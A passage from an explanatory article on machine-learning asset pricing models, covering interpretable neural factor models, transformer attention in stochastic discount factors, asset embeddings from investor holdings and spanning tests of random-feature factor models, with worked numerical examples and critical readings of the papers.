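| 1 | Real estate | 2.19 | 7.61 | 1.3% | High capital spending, low working capital, little news |
| 2 | Information technology | 1.71 | 3.02 | 4.8% | More revenue from Asia, less from the US, more from "other" commodities |
| 3 | Real estate | 1.18 | 1.53 | 0.7% | Little energy exposure, high book-to-market, large size |
| 4 | Financials | 1.85 | 3.41 | 1.0% | High book-to-market, little agriculture, more "other" commodities |
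| 5 | Health care | 1.79 | 3.95 | 2.5% | Chemicals exposure, low price-to-earnings, high working capital |
| 6 | Energy | 3.06 | 5.76 | 3.5% | Energy exposure, little agriculture, low price-to-earnings |
| 7 | Industrials | 1.64 | 2.70 | 1.2% | Metals exposure, high price-to-earnings, high return on equity |
| 8 | Utilities | 1.94 | 6.49 | 3.0% | Energy exposure, few "other" commodities, high book-to-market |
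| 9 | Consumer discretionary | 1.34 | 0.89 | 1.9% | Little agriculture, small size, low return on equity |
| 10 | Information technology | 1.31 | 1.75 | 1.0% | Small size, more revenue from Asia, little news |

Some of these identities are convincing. Factor 6 is plainly an energy factor, and companies outside the utilities sector have much smaller loadings on factor 8. Others are close to arbitrary. Factor 3 has a membership concentration of only 1.18, and factor 9's loadings are larger outside its home sector than inside it. No factor has materials, consumer staples or communication services as its home sector. The market factor has the clearest name and by far the highest R², but the researchers added it by hand.

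Alouadi and Lehalle also point out that every membership concentration is above one, but this is guaranteed because the home sector is by definition the one with the highest average. Even a factor made of noise would have a ratio above one. Nine of the ten loading concentrations are also above one, which is better evidence because nothing forces them to be.

The utilities and health care factors gained while the market fell 38% over the 2020 crash and the 2022 decline, and the technology and financials factors lost money. These results fit the factors' names, but they come from a single training run, and only the 2022 decline falls in the 2022–2024 test period.

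### Did the network discover the sectors?

To measure how well the map separates sectors, Alouadi and Lehalle use a silhouette score. For each stock, it compares the average distance to companies in its own sector with the average distance to those in the nearest other sector:

(distance to nearest other sector − distance to own sector)/(the larger of the two)

The average score was 0.38 for their model and 0.28 for the conditional autoencoder. This means that the nearest other sector was roughly 1.6 times as far away as a stock's own sector in their model and 1.4 times as far in the autoencoder. The two models did equally well on another measure, with a pair of stocks from the same sector closer together than a pair from different sectors about 98% of the time. The autoencoder did slightly better at placing stocks next to those whose returns they most resemble.

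The network was given each company's sector, so a map that separates sectors may only be reproducing one of its inputs. Alouadi and Lehalle accept that part of the alignment with sectors is expected, but argue that the map can't be reduced to the sector label because it also separates companies within a sector. Apple and Juniper Networks are both information-technology companies, yet their similarity is −0.23 on a scale from −1 to 1, because they differ in size, valuation, leverage and profitability. Microsoft's nearest neighbours are Adobe, Synopsys and Nvidia, which resemble it in more than their sector.

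The reply shows that the other characteristics also matter, but not that the sectors would have emerged without the sector label, and the factors are named after sectors, not after differences within them. The ablations in the paper change the training loss and the averaging window. A more direct test would be to retrain the model without the sector label and measure how far the silhouette score falls. Even that test would leave some sector information in the inputs, since a company's share of revenue from energy nearly determines its sector.

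The same objection applies to another of the paper's tests. Alouadi and Lehalle trained the model on 204 companies and then added the other 35. The new companies appeared in their correct sectors on the map, but the model had their sector labels. The accuracy of its risk forecasts barely changed, which is more impressive.

The sector structure seems useful for predicting risk. The network was trained only to explain returns and their covariance, so it could have learned to give the sector label no weight if sectors had not mattered. The table compares the models in the test period. The last column is for a portfolio where every stock contributes equally to risk, and a figure below one there means the model overestimated risk.

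| Model | Covariance loss (lower is better) | R² | Realised variance divided by predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD-DFM | 302 | 52.6% | 0.82 |
| Principal components | 304 | 51.4% | 0.71 |
| Sparse principal components | 303 | 51.2% | 0.73 |
| IPCA | 309 | 49.9% | 0.71 |
| Conditional autoencoder | 309 | 48.7% | 0.71 |

The new model performed best on all three measures, narrowly on the first two. So its interpretable factors did not make it less accurate, at least for large companies that survived the whole period.

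None of these results concern average returns. Alouadi and Lehalle do not estimate risk premia for their factors, and most of the factors are close to being industries. Pukthuanthong and colleagues give industries as their example of something that moves stocks together without earning a premium. A factor that mostly holds energy companies is easy to name, but investors can diversify away much of its risk by also holding other industries.

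## What does an attention model add, and can it be read?

In IPCA, the conditional autoencoder and most of their relatives, a stock's loading or forecast depends only on that stock's own characteristics. Attention comes from the transformer, the type of network behind large language models, where it adjusts each word's representation to the words around it. In asset pricing, it lets the characteristics of other stocks affect a stock's loading or forecast, with learned weights. These weights look interpretable because each one links two named companies.

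Kelly, Kuznetsov and colleagues placed a transformer inside the SDF in *Artificial Intelligence Asset Pricing Models* (2025). They also built a linear version simple enough to work through by hand. The figures below are from the January 2025 version of the paper, which they revised in June 2026.

### From characteristics to portfolio weights

The model outputs a portfolio rather than a forecast. The list w contains a weight for every stock, with negative weights for stocks to sell short. If r lists the next month's excess returns, the portfolio earns w·r and the SDF is 1 − w·r. Training minimises the average of (1 − w·r)², which favours high, steady returns and so amounts to seeking the highest Sharpe ratio. The portfolio with the highest possible Sharpe ratio also prices every stock.

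In the simplest version, the weights are linear in the characteristics:

w = X·λ

X has a row for each stock and a column for each characteristic, and λ (lambda) holds one number per characteristic. If λ is 1 for book-to-market and 0 for everything else, each stock's weight is its book-to-market rank, and the portfolio is a kind of value factor. In general, the portfolio combines factors that each weight stocks by one characteristic, in fixed proportions given by λ.

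Attention multiplies this by a matrix A with a row and a column for every stock:

w = A·X·λ, with A = X·W·X′

The entry of A in row i and column j determines how much stock j's signal contributes to the weight on stock i. The model computes A again each month from the stocks' characteristics, because learning each entry separately would fail as soon as a company listed or delisted. Training chooses only λ and the matrix W, which has a row and a column for each characteristic. If W is the identity matrix, the entry for two stocks is large when their characteristics are similar. Other choices of W can ignore some characteristics or link different ones, such as one stock's value characteristic and another's momentum.

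### Two stocks

This example uses only two stocks, Alder and Birch, from the invented companies in the first section. Alder has a rank of 0.4 on value and 0.2 on momentum, while Birch has 0.2 on value and 0.4 on momentum. λ is 1 for value and 0 for momentum. Without attention, the weights are the value ranks, 0.4 and 0.2, so the portfolio holds twice as much Alder as Birch.

With W as the identity matrix, the entries of A are:

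- Alder with itself: 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.20
- Birch with itself: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.20
- Alder with Birch: 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16

The new weights are:

- Alder: 0.20 × 0.4 + 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.112
- Birch: 0.16 × 0.4 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.104

Birch now gets almost as much weight as Alder because it resembles a stock with a higher value rank. If Birch's momentum were −0.4 instead, the entry linking the two stocks would be zero. The weights would then be 0.08 and 0.04, again a ratio of two to one.

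The same weights come out if the multiplication starts from the other end:

w = X·(W·X′X·λ)

X′X measures how the characteristics overlap across stocks. In the original example, its entry for value with itself is 0.20 and for value with momentum is 0.16, so the bracket equals (0.20, 0.16). Alder's weight is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.112, as before. In this form, the model is the linear one without attention, except that the coefficient on each characteristic changes from month to month. Momentum's coefficient is 0.16 this month, even though its entry in λ is zero, because high-value stocks also have high momentum.

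### Cleaner signals or better timing?

Kelly and colleagues interpret each order of multiplication differently. In the first, attention reduces noise in a signal. A stock's book-to-market ratio is an imperfect measure of its expected return, and if similar stocks have similar expected returns, averaging in their ratios should remove some of the error. In the second, attention performs factor timing. The overlaps in X′X describe the state of the market, and the model uses them to set how much of each characteristic factor to hold.

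The two readings describe the same portfolio, so no test on returns can distinguish them. In an appendix, Kelly and colleagues favour timing and write that a factor built with attention "is actually a factor-timing portfolio". Timing is also the simpler description, because other stocks enter the linear model only through market-wide overlaps. Two companies with identical characteristics therefore always get identical weights, and the same is true in the full transformer. The transformer can't learn that one company supplies another unless their characteristics reveal it.

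The algebra in the appendix makes the timing even more concrete. With 132 characteristics, the most flexible linear version has about 2.3 million coefficients, and Kelly and colleagues train it on only 60 months of returns. A penalty on large coefficients settles everything the data leave open. The solution then reduces to one number per training month:

factor weights this month = Σ c_s · (similarity of this month to month s) · (factor returns after month s)

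The sum runs over the 60 training months, c_s is the number for month s, and the similarity compares how the characteristics overlap in the two months. Roughly, the model holds the factors that did well after months when the characteristics overlapped as they do now. An economist could discuss this strategy, and it is far easier to follow than 2.3 million coefficients.

### Splitting the attention matrix

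A different test separates the two-way links in A from the one-way ones:

A = (A + A′)/2 + (A − A′)/2

In the symmetric part, on the left, Alder's signal affects Birch as much as Birch's affects Alder. In the antisymmetric part, the two effects are equal in size but opposite in sign. If W links the value of the receiving stock to the momentum of the sending one, the entry from Birch to Alder is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the entry from Alder to Birch is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The symmetric part is then 0.10 in both directions, and the antisymmetric part is 0.06 from Birch to Alder and −0.06 from Alder to Birch.

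In earlier work, Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Lasse Pedersen showed that strategies using each stock's own signal can fully explain a symmetric strategy, but not an antisymmetric one. The antisymmetric part should therefore show what other stocks' information adds. On US data, its Sharpe ratio was 3.10, compared with 3.23 for the symmetric part, and their returns had a correlation of only 32%. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the cross-stock effects are "remarkably potent".

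That seems too strong, given how little attention changed the linear model. The model's returns with and without attention had a 90% correlation. An equal-risk mix of the two parts would have a Sharpe ratio of (3.23 + 3.10)/√(2 + 2 × 0.32) = 3.90, almost exactly the whole model's 3.89. If the parts carry equal risk, the antisymmetric part's correlation with the model without attention must be at least 0.48, and it would be about 0.73 if both parts were equally correlated with that model. In that case, much of what looks like information from other stocks is exposure to the same characteristic factors.

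### The full transformer

The nonlinear model passes the characteristics through ten identical blocks, each with its own parameters. If Y is the table that enters a block, the block does the following:

1. It computes the scores Y·W·Y′ for every pair of stocks.
2. The softmax function turns each stock's row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. A score of s becomes exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(s) over the row.
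3. The block uses these weights to average the rows of Y·V, where V is another learned matrix, and adds the result to Y.
4. A feed-forward layer transforms each stock's row separately, using max(0, Y·W₁ + b₁)·W₂ + b₂, and adds the result to its input.

After the last block, each stock still has 132 numbers, but they now mix its characteristics with those of other stocks. The portfolio weights are these numbers multiplied by λ. Residual connections, which add each step's result to its input, mainly help stabilize the training of deep networks.

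Softmax can make attention much more selective. Alder's scores of 0.20 with itself and 0.16 with Birch would become weights of 51% and 49%. If W were 100 times as large, the scores would be 20 and 16 and the weights 98% and 2%. Kelly and colleagues prove that as W grows, all the weight goes to the best-matching stocks, and they cite theoretical work suggesting that trained transformers tend towards this limit. But their empirical tests measure the portfolio's returns, so they don't show how selective attention is among stocks.

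The feed-forward layer has 256 neurons and, like an ordinary neural network, processes each stock separately. With one attention matrix per block, the model has about a million parameters.

### How well does it price stocks?

The tests used US stocks from 1963 to 2022, excluding companies below the first percentile of size on the New York Stock Exchange. Kelly and colleagues ranked each characteristic from −0.5 to 0.5 and retrained every model each month on the previous five years. For the transformer, they averaged ten training runs with different random starting points. They calculate the pricing error in the table from 132 characteristic factors, and it corresponds to the combination of those factors that the model prices worst. The last column shows the correlation between each model's SDF portfolio and the transformer's.

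| Model | Sharpe ratio, 1968–2022 | Pricing error, 1968–2022 | Sharpe ratio, from 2003 | Pricing error, from 2003 | Correlation with transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fama–French five factors and momentum | 1.05 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| q-factor with expected growth | 1.80 | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Linear in characteristics | 3.60 | 0.15 | 2.03 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Linear with attention | 3.89 | 0.14 | 2.25 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
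| Random features | 3.91 | 0.13 | 2.42 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Network without attention | 4.31 | 0.13 | 3.07 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Transformer | 4.57 | 0.09 | 3.37 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

The random-feature model is a wide, shallow network with 25,000 features that have random, untrained weights.

The largest gain comes from replacing six factors with a linear combination of 132 characteristics, which more than triples the Sharpe ratio, to 3.60, without a neural network. Adding nonlinear effects of a stock's own characteristics raises it to 4.31. Attention adds another 0.26, about a quarter of the transformer's advantage over the linear model.

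The gain from attention is small but statistically significant. From 1977 to 2016, the years when returns were available for every model, the transformer had a significant alpha relative to the network without attention (t-statistic 8.4). The reverse alpha was also significant (t-statistic 4.9), so each model earned returns that the other did not explain. In hindsight, the best mix of all the models would have put 60% in the transformer and 37% in the network without attention.

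Depth matters as much as attention. A transformer with a single block had a Sharpe ratio of 3.8, below the 4.31 of the network without attention, and the transformer's ratio was still rising at ten blocks. The comparison between the two networks is also imperfect because the one without attention has four hidden layers and about a third as many parameters, although Kelly and colleagues report that making it deeper didn't help.

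Every model performed much worse after 2002. The transformer's Sharpe ratio fell to 3.37 and its pricing error nearly quadrupled, though it still outperformed the other models. All the models did particularly poorly from 2017 to 2022.

### Small companies and trading costs

These returns are before trading costs, and the portfolios can sell any stock short. Both points matter because the highest Sharpe ratios come from the smallest companies. Kelly and colleagues retrained the models separately on four size groups, defined by percentiles of market value on the New York Stock Exchange.

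| Size group | Percentiles | Transformer's Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | 1–20 | 4.42 |
| Small | 20–50 | 3.23 |
| Large | 50–80 | 2.70 |
| Mega | Above 80 | 1.84 |

Among the mega stocks, the other machine-learning models had Sharpe ratios between 1.05 and 1.18. The attention model's proportional gain is largest among these stocks, which are the cheapest to trade, and this is the best evidence that attention adds something useful. Trading costs may still eliminate the gain. Lai (2025), in *Asset Pricing in Neural Network Models*, tested transformers on 420 large US companies and found the models' profitability "highly eroded by the high turnover rate".

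Fu and colleagues use a transformer to separate risk compensation from mispricing. They subtract trading costs of 0.2% of turnover and don't allow short selling. Between November 2009 and December 2020, portfolios based on their total return forecasts had net Sharpe ratios of 1.08 to 1.14. Portfolios based on a network that uses only each firm's own characteristics had ratios of 1.00 to 1.07, and an equally weighted portfolio of all the stocks had 0.83. All 167 companies in the sample had complete records from 1965 to 2020, so the sample leaves out every company that failed during that period.

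### Do the readings carry over to the deep model?

Factor timing explains the linear version well, but attention adds little to it. Kelly and colleagues write that this version "largely fails to unlock any benefits of cross-asset information sharing". One likely reason is that overlaps among characteristics change slowly. Cheap companies tend to invest little in most years, so factor weights that depend on such overlaps would usually stay nearly constant.

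The transformer's returns have a correlation of 0.78 with those of the linear model meant to explain it, so the linear version accounts for about 61% of the variation in the transformer's returns. The rest includes whatever the transformer gains from nonlinearity and depth, which the linear version lacks by design. Kelly and colleagues did not split the deep model into symmetric and antisymmetric parts, because each block mixes information that earlier blocks have already mixed. They left that split to later research.

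The linear attention model has no alpha once its returns are regressed on the transformer's, which they take as indirect evidence that cross-stock information drives much of the transformer's performance too. But the linear model without attention and the random-feature model have no positive alpha relative to the transformer either, and neither uses information from other stocks. The result therefore shows that the transformer is better than all three models, but it doesn't show why.

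In the table, the transformer portfolio's correlations with traditional factor models are even lower. The six-factor portfolio explains 4% of the variation in its returns and the q-factor portfolio 12%, compared with 58% for the portfolio that is linear in characteristics. These figures compare whole portfolios, whose factor weights may be fixed or change over time, so the transformer portfolio could hold the same six factors in different proportions and still have a low correlation with the six-factor portfolio.

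### Do attention weights explain the output?

A large attention weight does not necessarily mean a large effect. Suppose that, for Alder, the softmax assigns a weight of 0.9 to Birch and 0.1 to Cedar, and the values being averaged are 0.01 for Birch and 2.0 for Cedar. Birch then contributes 0.009 to the result and Cedar contributes 0.2. A reader looking only at the weights would wrongly conclude that Birch had the larger effect. The residual connection then adds Alder's own numbers, which could outweigh both contributions.

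In the ten-block model, the weights also stop referring to single companies after the first block. By then, the row labelled "Birch" contains information from many other stocks, so a weight on it in the fifth block isn't a weight on Birch's characteristics alone.

The linear version avoids these complications, but its most flexible form is a sum of many attention matrices, known as heads, each with its own W and λ. Like latent factors, the heads can be recombined without changing the portfolio, so an individual head has no fixed meaning without a convention for dividing the sum into heads. Kelly and colleagues propose one similar to that used in principal components analysis.

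The training objective also makes links between stocks harder to interpret. A portfolio with a high Sharpe ratio needs stocks that offset one another's risk as well as stocks with high expected returns, so the model could link two stocks because one hedges the other, even if no information passes between the companies.

*Volatility Surface Reconstruction using Deep Learning under No-Arbitrage Constraints* (2026) is similarly cautious about attention weights in the options market. Its transformer estimates missing option prices from quoted ones, and the attention weights follow sensible patterns. For example, the model relies on more distant quotes where data are scarce. But the paper treats the weights as descriptive, not as causal evidence of what the network learned. A more direct check is to change one company's characteristics, run the model again and see how the weights on other companies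 change. This measures the effect of the whole network, but it has the same weaknesses as the importance scores for single characteristics.

### Looking for real links between companies

Fu and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to interpret attention in a pricing model. They trained separate networks for total returns, risk compensation and mispricing, then grouped the companies by the output of each network's last attention layer, which gave two groups for every network. In the risk network, one group had more volatile stocks with more extreme daily gains. In the mispricing network, one group was more profitable and financially stronger, while the other had more difficulty raising finance.

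For each company, they also picked the three others most often grouped with it and searched company reports, regulatory filings and court records for a connection.

| | Total return | Risk | Mispricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs examined | 402 | 409 | 373 |
| Documented business link | 128 | 124 | 102 |
| Similar characteristics only | 142 | 157 | 134 |
| Neither | 132 | 128 | 137 |
| Share with some support | 67.2% | 68.7% | 63.3% |

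Over half of the supported pairs merely have similar characteristics. The networks' only inputs are characteristics, so they should group similar companies whether or not the grouping has any economic significance. Documented links cover just 27% to 32% of pairs, and some are weak. Boeing is a major customer of Curtiss-Wright, but Wells Fargo is linked to Disney as a trustee for its bonds. Fu and colleagues looked for evidence after the networks had chosen the pairs, and they give no figure for randomly chosen pairs. Among 167 large, long-lived American companies, a determined search might find a shared customer or product market for many random pairs too.

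The importance scores are more informative about how the networks differ. Measures of past returns and market risk received 39% of the importance in the risk network and 17% in the mispricing network. Valuation and payout measures received 10% and 22%, respectively, and investment and growth measures 9% and 19%. This division is at least consistent with the names of the two components, though those names come from the method rather than from what the networks learned.

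### Simpler maps of influence

Avramov and He (2026), in *Stochastic Discount Factors with Cross-Asset Spillovers*, kept the idea of cross-stock information but gave up the transformer. Their portfolio weights are

w = Ψ′·S·Λ

where S holds the signals, Λ has one weight per signal, and Ψ (psi) is a matrix of links between assets. The formula looks like linear attention, but Ψ doesn't depend on the month's characteristics. It stays fixed between re-estimations, which use ten years of data. A fixed matrix needs a fixed list of assets, so Avramov and He apply it to portfolios sorted on characteristics instead of individual companies.

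On 138 long-short portfolios, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 2.21, which was 0.79 higher than that of a version where each portfolio's signals affected only its own weight. Investment, value and profitability signals received the largest weights. Momentum and short-term reversal received little weight, almost the opposite of the ranking Gu and colleagues found for return forecasts. Portfolios whose signals mainly affected the weights of others tended to hold large companies with low turnover, while the portfolios they affected tended to hold smaller, more heavily traded ones. This fits an old explanation in which news affects the prices of large companies first.

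The individual links are less reliable than this overall pattern. Ψ has 138 × 138 = 19,044 entries, and each estimate uses 120 months of returns, so the estimates must depend heavily on the penalty on large entries. Avramov and He also point out that an asset can rank highly because it balances risks elsewhere in the strategy. The Sharpe ratio fell to 1.58 for 2000–2023, and the five-year figure was around 1.2 by the end of 2023.

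Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Informed Deep Factor Model for Statistical Arbitrage*, restrict attention to predetermined connections between stocks. Each day, they remove at least five leading components from the correlations among stock returns, then connect each stock to the 20 others with which it has the strongest remaining relationship, positive or negative. The network can use only these connections when it computes the stock's loading on a single factor. On daily US data from 2015 to 2024, trading on the model's residuals had a Sharpe ratio of 1.78.

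A reader can check the map of connections between stocks before training, which isn't possible with ordinary attention. But a connection shows only that two stocks have moved together, and the network can still change the weight it gives each connection. Zhu and colleagues note that the components they remove "need not correspond one-to-one to economically interpretable risk factors", so the map doesn't come with an economic interpretation.

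### Learning about stocks from who owns them

Investor portfolios offer another source of information about how companies relate to one another. Chicago Booth Review's *Can AI Map Wall Street’s Genome?*, an article of August 2026, describes research that treats a portfolio like a sentence and its stocks like words. The main study is by Gabaix, Koijen and colleagues (2025), in *Asset Embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an object, with similar objects getting similar lists. Their simplest model learns the embeddings from the size of each investor's holdings:

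log holding of stock a by investor i = λ_i·x_a + δ_i + δ_a + error

Here x_a is the stock's embedding, λ_i is the investor's taste for each of its elements, and the two δ terms account for the investor's wealth and the company's size. The argument for using holdings is that investors act on everything they know, including information that no database records. If their strategies differ enough, a researcher can recover that information from what they own.

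The transformer version adapts BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Gabaix and colleagues list each portfolio from its largest holding to its smallest, hide 15% of the stocks and train the network to identify them. Attention adjusts a stock's embedding to the rest of the portfolio:

x_a in portfolio i = Σ_b exp(x_a·x_b)·x_b / Σ_b exp(x_a·x_b)

where b runs over the stocks in the portfolio. The full network first multiplies the embeddings by learned matrices. Apple's embedding therefore moves towards computer hardware in a portfolio with Dell and Intel, and towards digital media in one with Netflix and Spotify.

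The data covered US stock holdings of mutual funds, exchange-traded funds, hedge funds and similar investors from 2005 to 2022. Four-number embeddings explained over 50% of the differences in companies' relative valuations, compared with 15% for four standard characteristics, and 128-number embeddings explained over 70%. Six-number embeddings were slightly worse at explaining the tendency of stocks to move together than the characteristics behind the Fama–French factors and momentum, but larger embeddings were better. The transformer was by far the best at identifying hidden holdings, but simpler methods based on principal components did well on the other two tasks, and Chicago Booth Review reports that one of them beat the transformer on valuations.

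The valuation result is partly circular. Value funds buy cheap stocks and growth funds buy expensive ones, so a list of a company's owners already contains a lot of information about how the market values it. None of the three tests concerns average returns, so they can't show whether investors earn a premium for holding stocks with a particular embedding.

The embeddings have the same rotation problem as other latent factors, but distances between stocks are easier to interpret. According to Chicago Booth Review, Apple's nine nearest neighbours in late 2022 included Microsoft and Alphabet, but also Costco, Disney and Nike. Citigroup's included Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo, but also ExxonMobil and Altria. Both groups span several industries, and it isn't obvious what their members have in common besides their owners.

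Gabaix and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers have no direct economic interpretation and propose using a language model to interpret them. They give it transcripts of earnings calls from a group of companies and ask it to summarise the risks or growth opportunities the companies share. The transcripts make invented facts less likely, but a language model can probably find a common theme in almost any group of large companies. In a fair test, the model would also summarise random groups, and people would try to tell from the summaries which groups came from the embeddings.

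## Do known factors and the state of the economy explain what these models earn?

Researchers can study a model's returns without understanding its weights. If familiar factors account for everything its portfolio earns, an investor can treat the model as a mixture of those factors. The spanning test from the first section checks for this, and its results have varied widely across models. Known factors explain almost none of the profits of the strongest stock-level models, but a celebrated market-timing model with 12,000 inputs turned out to be close to a simple momentum strategy.

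### Reading a spanning regression

The regression has the model's portfolio return on the left and the returns of the known factors on the right:

r_model = α + b₁·f₁ + … + b_K·f_K + ε

Suppose a model's portfolio returns an average of 1.00% a month, with a standard deviation of 4%. The known factors are value, which averages 0.3% a month with a standard deviation of 3%, and momentum, which averages 0.6% with a standard deviation of 4%. The two factors are uncorrelated. The portfolio's loadings, estimated from 240 months of data, are 0.4 on value and 0.5 on momentum.

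- **Alpha:** the loadings account for 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.42% of the average return, which leaves an alpha of 0.58% a month.
- **R²:** the factors account for 0.4² × 3² + 0.5² × 4² = 5.44 of the total variance of 16, or 34%.
- **Significance:** the residual has a standard deviation of √10.56 = 3.25%, so the t-statistic of alpha is about 0.58/(3.25/√240) = 2.8.

R² measures how much of the month-to-month variation in a portfolio's returns the factors explain, while alpha is the part of its average return that they don't explain. Factors can explain 95% of the variation and still leave a significant alpha, or explain only 5% and leave none.

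The model's annual information ratio, which is its alpha divided by its residual standard deviation, is 0.62. Adding the square of this ratio to the squared Sharpe ratio of the best mix of known factors gives the highest squared Sharpe ratio possible from combining the model with those factors. The best mix of value and momentum also happens to have a Sharpe ratio of 0.62, so adding the model would raise it to √(0.62² + 0.62²) = 0.88.

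### What a large alpha can mean

Alpha depends on the benchmark, so a large alpha does not necessarily mean that the model found a new source of returns. The regression may leave out a known characteristic, an interaction between characteristics, or changes over time in the model's factor exposures.

Timing alone can produce a sizeable alpha. Suppose a model trades only momentum, holding 1.5 units in calm months and 0.5 in volatile ones, with calm and volatile months equally common. Momentum averages 1.0% with a standard deviation of 3% in calm months, and 0.2% with a standard deviation of 5% in volatile months. The model's portfolio then averages 0.8% a month. A regression of its returns on momentum gives a loading of 0.77, an R² of 75% and an alpha of 0.34% a month, even though the portfolio holds only momentum. Alpha would be zero if the benchmark included a momentum factor scaled by the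 same rule.

### Networks trained on past returns

An alpha has fewer possible explanations when the model has only one kind of input. In *StockGPT*, Mai (2024) trained a small transformer only on daily US stock returns up to 2000, then tested it on 2001–2023 without retraining. The model sorts returns into 402 bins and predicts the next day's bin from the previous 256 days, much as a language model predicts the next word.

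A version that forecast 20 days ahead and traded monthly earned 13% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 1.0. It explained the average returns of the momentum factor and the short- and long-term reversal factors, but they did not explain its own. Against 11 known factors, including those three, the portfolio had an alpha of 16% a year (t-statistic 4.7). Because this alpha was higher than the average return, exposure to the known factors must have lowered the portfolio's return on balance.

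Mai interprets this alpha as a new pricing effect. But the network had no accounting data, so the alpha must come either from better timing of the named price patterns or from more detailed ones. Returns also depend on company size. The version that traded every day earned 119% a year with equal weights but 27% with value weights, and its Sharpe ratio fell from 6.5 to 1.0.

In a more recent study, Döbelt (2026), in *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series*, took a recurrent network apart and found two old strategies inside. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network reads a series one day at a time and keeps a running memory c:

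c_t = f_t·c_{t−1} + i_t·c̃_t

Here f is the share of the old memory the network keeps, c̃ is the new information, and i is the share of that information the network stores. Both shares lie between zero and one, and the network learns how to set them. Döbelt gave it 60 days of a stock's returns, some macroeconomic and financial variables, and an embedding of the company's sector. The network predicted whether each S&P 500 stock would beat the median stock the next day.

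The part of the signal based on past returns was short-term reversal. The sector embeddings worked as an industry momentum factor, favouring sectors that had been doing well. That makes sense because each network was trained on three years of data and then used to trade for a year with fixed embeddings, so the embeddings would reflect the sectors' recent performance.

Economists documented both effects in the 1990s, and one explanation for industry momentum is that news spreads slowly between industries. The translation therefore connects the network to existing theories. The network may still have a nonzero alpha, since it can combine familiar signals in ways that the standard factors don't. After 2008, annual returns were far below those of the late 1990s, with the partial exception of 2020. This is unsurprising, since other traders already knew the signals.

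### Thousands of random factors

The arbitrage pricing theory (APT), which Stephen Ross proposed in 1976, assumes that a few common factors drive stock returns. In *APT or "AIPT"?*, Didisheim, Ke and colleagues (2025) instead propose an "artificial intelligence pricing theory", which holds that there are very many factors and that a model should include as many as possible.

They generate the factors at random from 130 characteristics. For each pair of factors, a computer draws one random number per characteristic, collected in the list ω, and calculates two new characteristics for every stock:

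sin(γ·ω·x) and cos(γ·ω·x)

where x lists the stock's original characteristics and γ sets how sharply the curves bend. The new characteristics, known as random Fourier features, serve as portfolio weights, so each one defines a factor.

For example, suppose the stock Alder ranks 0.4 on value and 0.2 on momentum, and Birch ranks 0.2 and 0.4. If γ is 1 and the random numbers are 1.5 for value and −2 for momentum, Alder's weight is sin(0.6 − 0.4) = 0.20 and Birch's is sin(0.3 − 0.8) = −0.48. If Alder then returns 3.0% and Birch 1.5%, the factor returns 0.20 × 3.0 − 0.48 × 1.5 = −0.12%. Drawing 0.5 and 1.0 instead gives a second factor with weights of 0.39 and 0.48 and a return of 1.89%, but neither factor has any meaning on its own.

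The largest model has 360,000 of these factors. Its SDF portfolio combines them with coefficients λ, estimated from the previous 360 months:

λ = (z·I + average of F·F′)⁻¹ · (average of F)

F lists the factor returns in a month, I is the identity matrix, and z is a penalty that keeps the coefficients small.

### Why might more factors price stocks better?

Adding factors gives the model a larger set of random curves, which can come closer to the true SDF, whatever its shape, but the data cannot determine all the coefficients.

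Overfitting is worst when the number of factors is close to the number of months, because only one set of coefficients then fits the training data exactly, and those coefficients are usually extreme. With more factors than that, many sets fit exactly, and the penalty selects the one with the smallest coefficients. *The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, 2025) explains that adding factors gives more sets to choose from, so the selected coefficients get smaller and the portfolio becomes steadier.

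Didisheim and colleagues prove that adding factors keeps improving performance unless a few directions dominate the factors' movement, in which case performance levels off after a handful. In their tests from 1993 to 2023, performance kept improving up to the largest model.

| Model | Out-of-sample Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Fama–French five factors and momentum | 0.74 |
| q-factor with expected growth | 1.2 |
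| Random features of the Fama–French and momentum characteristics | 1.9–2.5 |
| 5 principal components of the 360,000 factors | 1.3 |
| 25 principal components of the 360,000 factors | 2.9 |
| All 360,000 factors | 3.7 |

The principal component results suggest that a few named factors would not explain most of what these models earn. Even with 25 components, the Sharpe ratio is a fifth lower, because components that account for little of the variation in returns still earn a lot relative to their risk.

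The spanning regressions cover August 2002 to December 2016, with every portfolio scaled to 10% annual volatility. Against each of five well-known models, the large model had an alpha of between 39% and 44% a year, with t-statistics of 13 or more. The five models' alphas against the large model ranged from −4.3% to 3.9%, and none was significant.

The model in the third row of the table helps explain that alpha. It uses only the characteristics behind the Fama–French and momentum factors, yet its Sharpe ratio is roughly three times theirs. Much of the alpha in an ordinary spanning regression therefore comes from using five familiar characteristics more flexibly. The rest of the gain, up to a Sharpe ratio of 3.7, comes from the wider set of characteristics.

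Very small companies also contribute heavily. A model trained only on the largest fifth of stocks, by New York Stock Exchange size, had a Sharpe ratio of about 1.6. That is still more than twice the 0.74 that the Fama–French and momentum factors had with stocks of all sizes.

### Do the returns follow the economy?

If known factors can't explain the profits, perhaps the state of the economy can. Didisheim and colleagues reason that a portfolio with a higher Sharpe ratio is a better estimate of the true SDF, which depends on what investors expect to happen to the economy. Its returns should then forecast economic conditions. For each economic series y and each horizon h from one to 36 months, they estimate

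y_{t+h} − y_t = a + b·R_t + recent values of y + error

R_t is the SDF portfolio's return over the past 12 months, measured in standard deviations. The coefficient b is how much the series tends to change after the portfolio has a year one standard deviation better than usual. The table lists the estimates of b.

| Economic series | Change | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | +3% | 3 years |
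| Employment | +1.25% | 3 years |
| Consumption | +0.7% | 3 years |
| Housing starts | +9% | 3 years |
| Consumer sentiment | +9% | 3 years |
| Consumer prices | −1% | 3 years |
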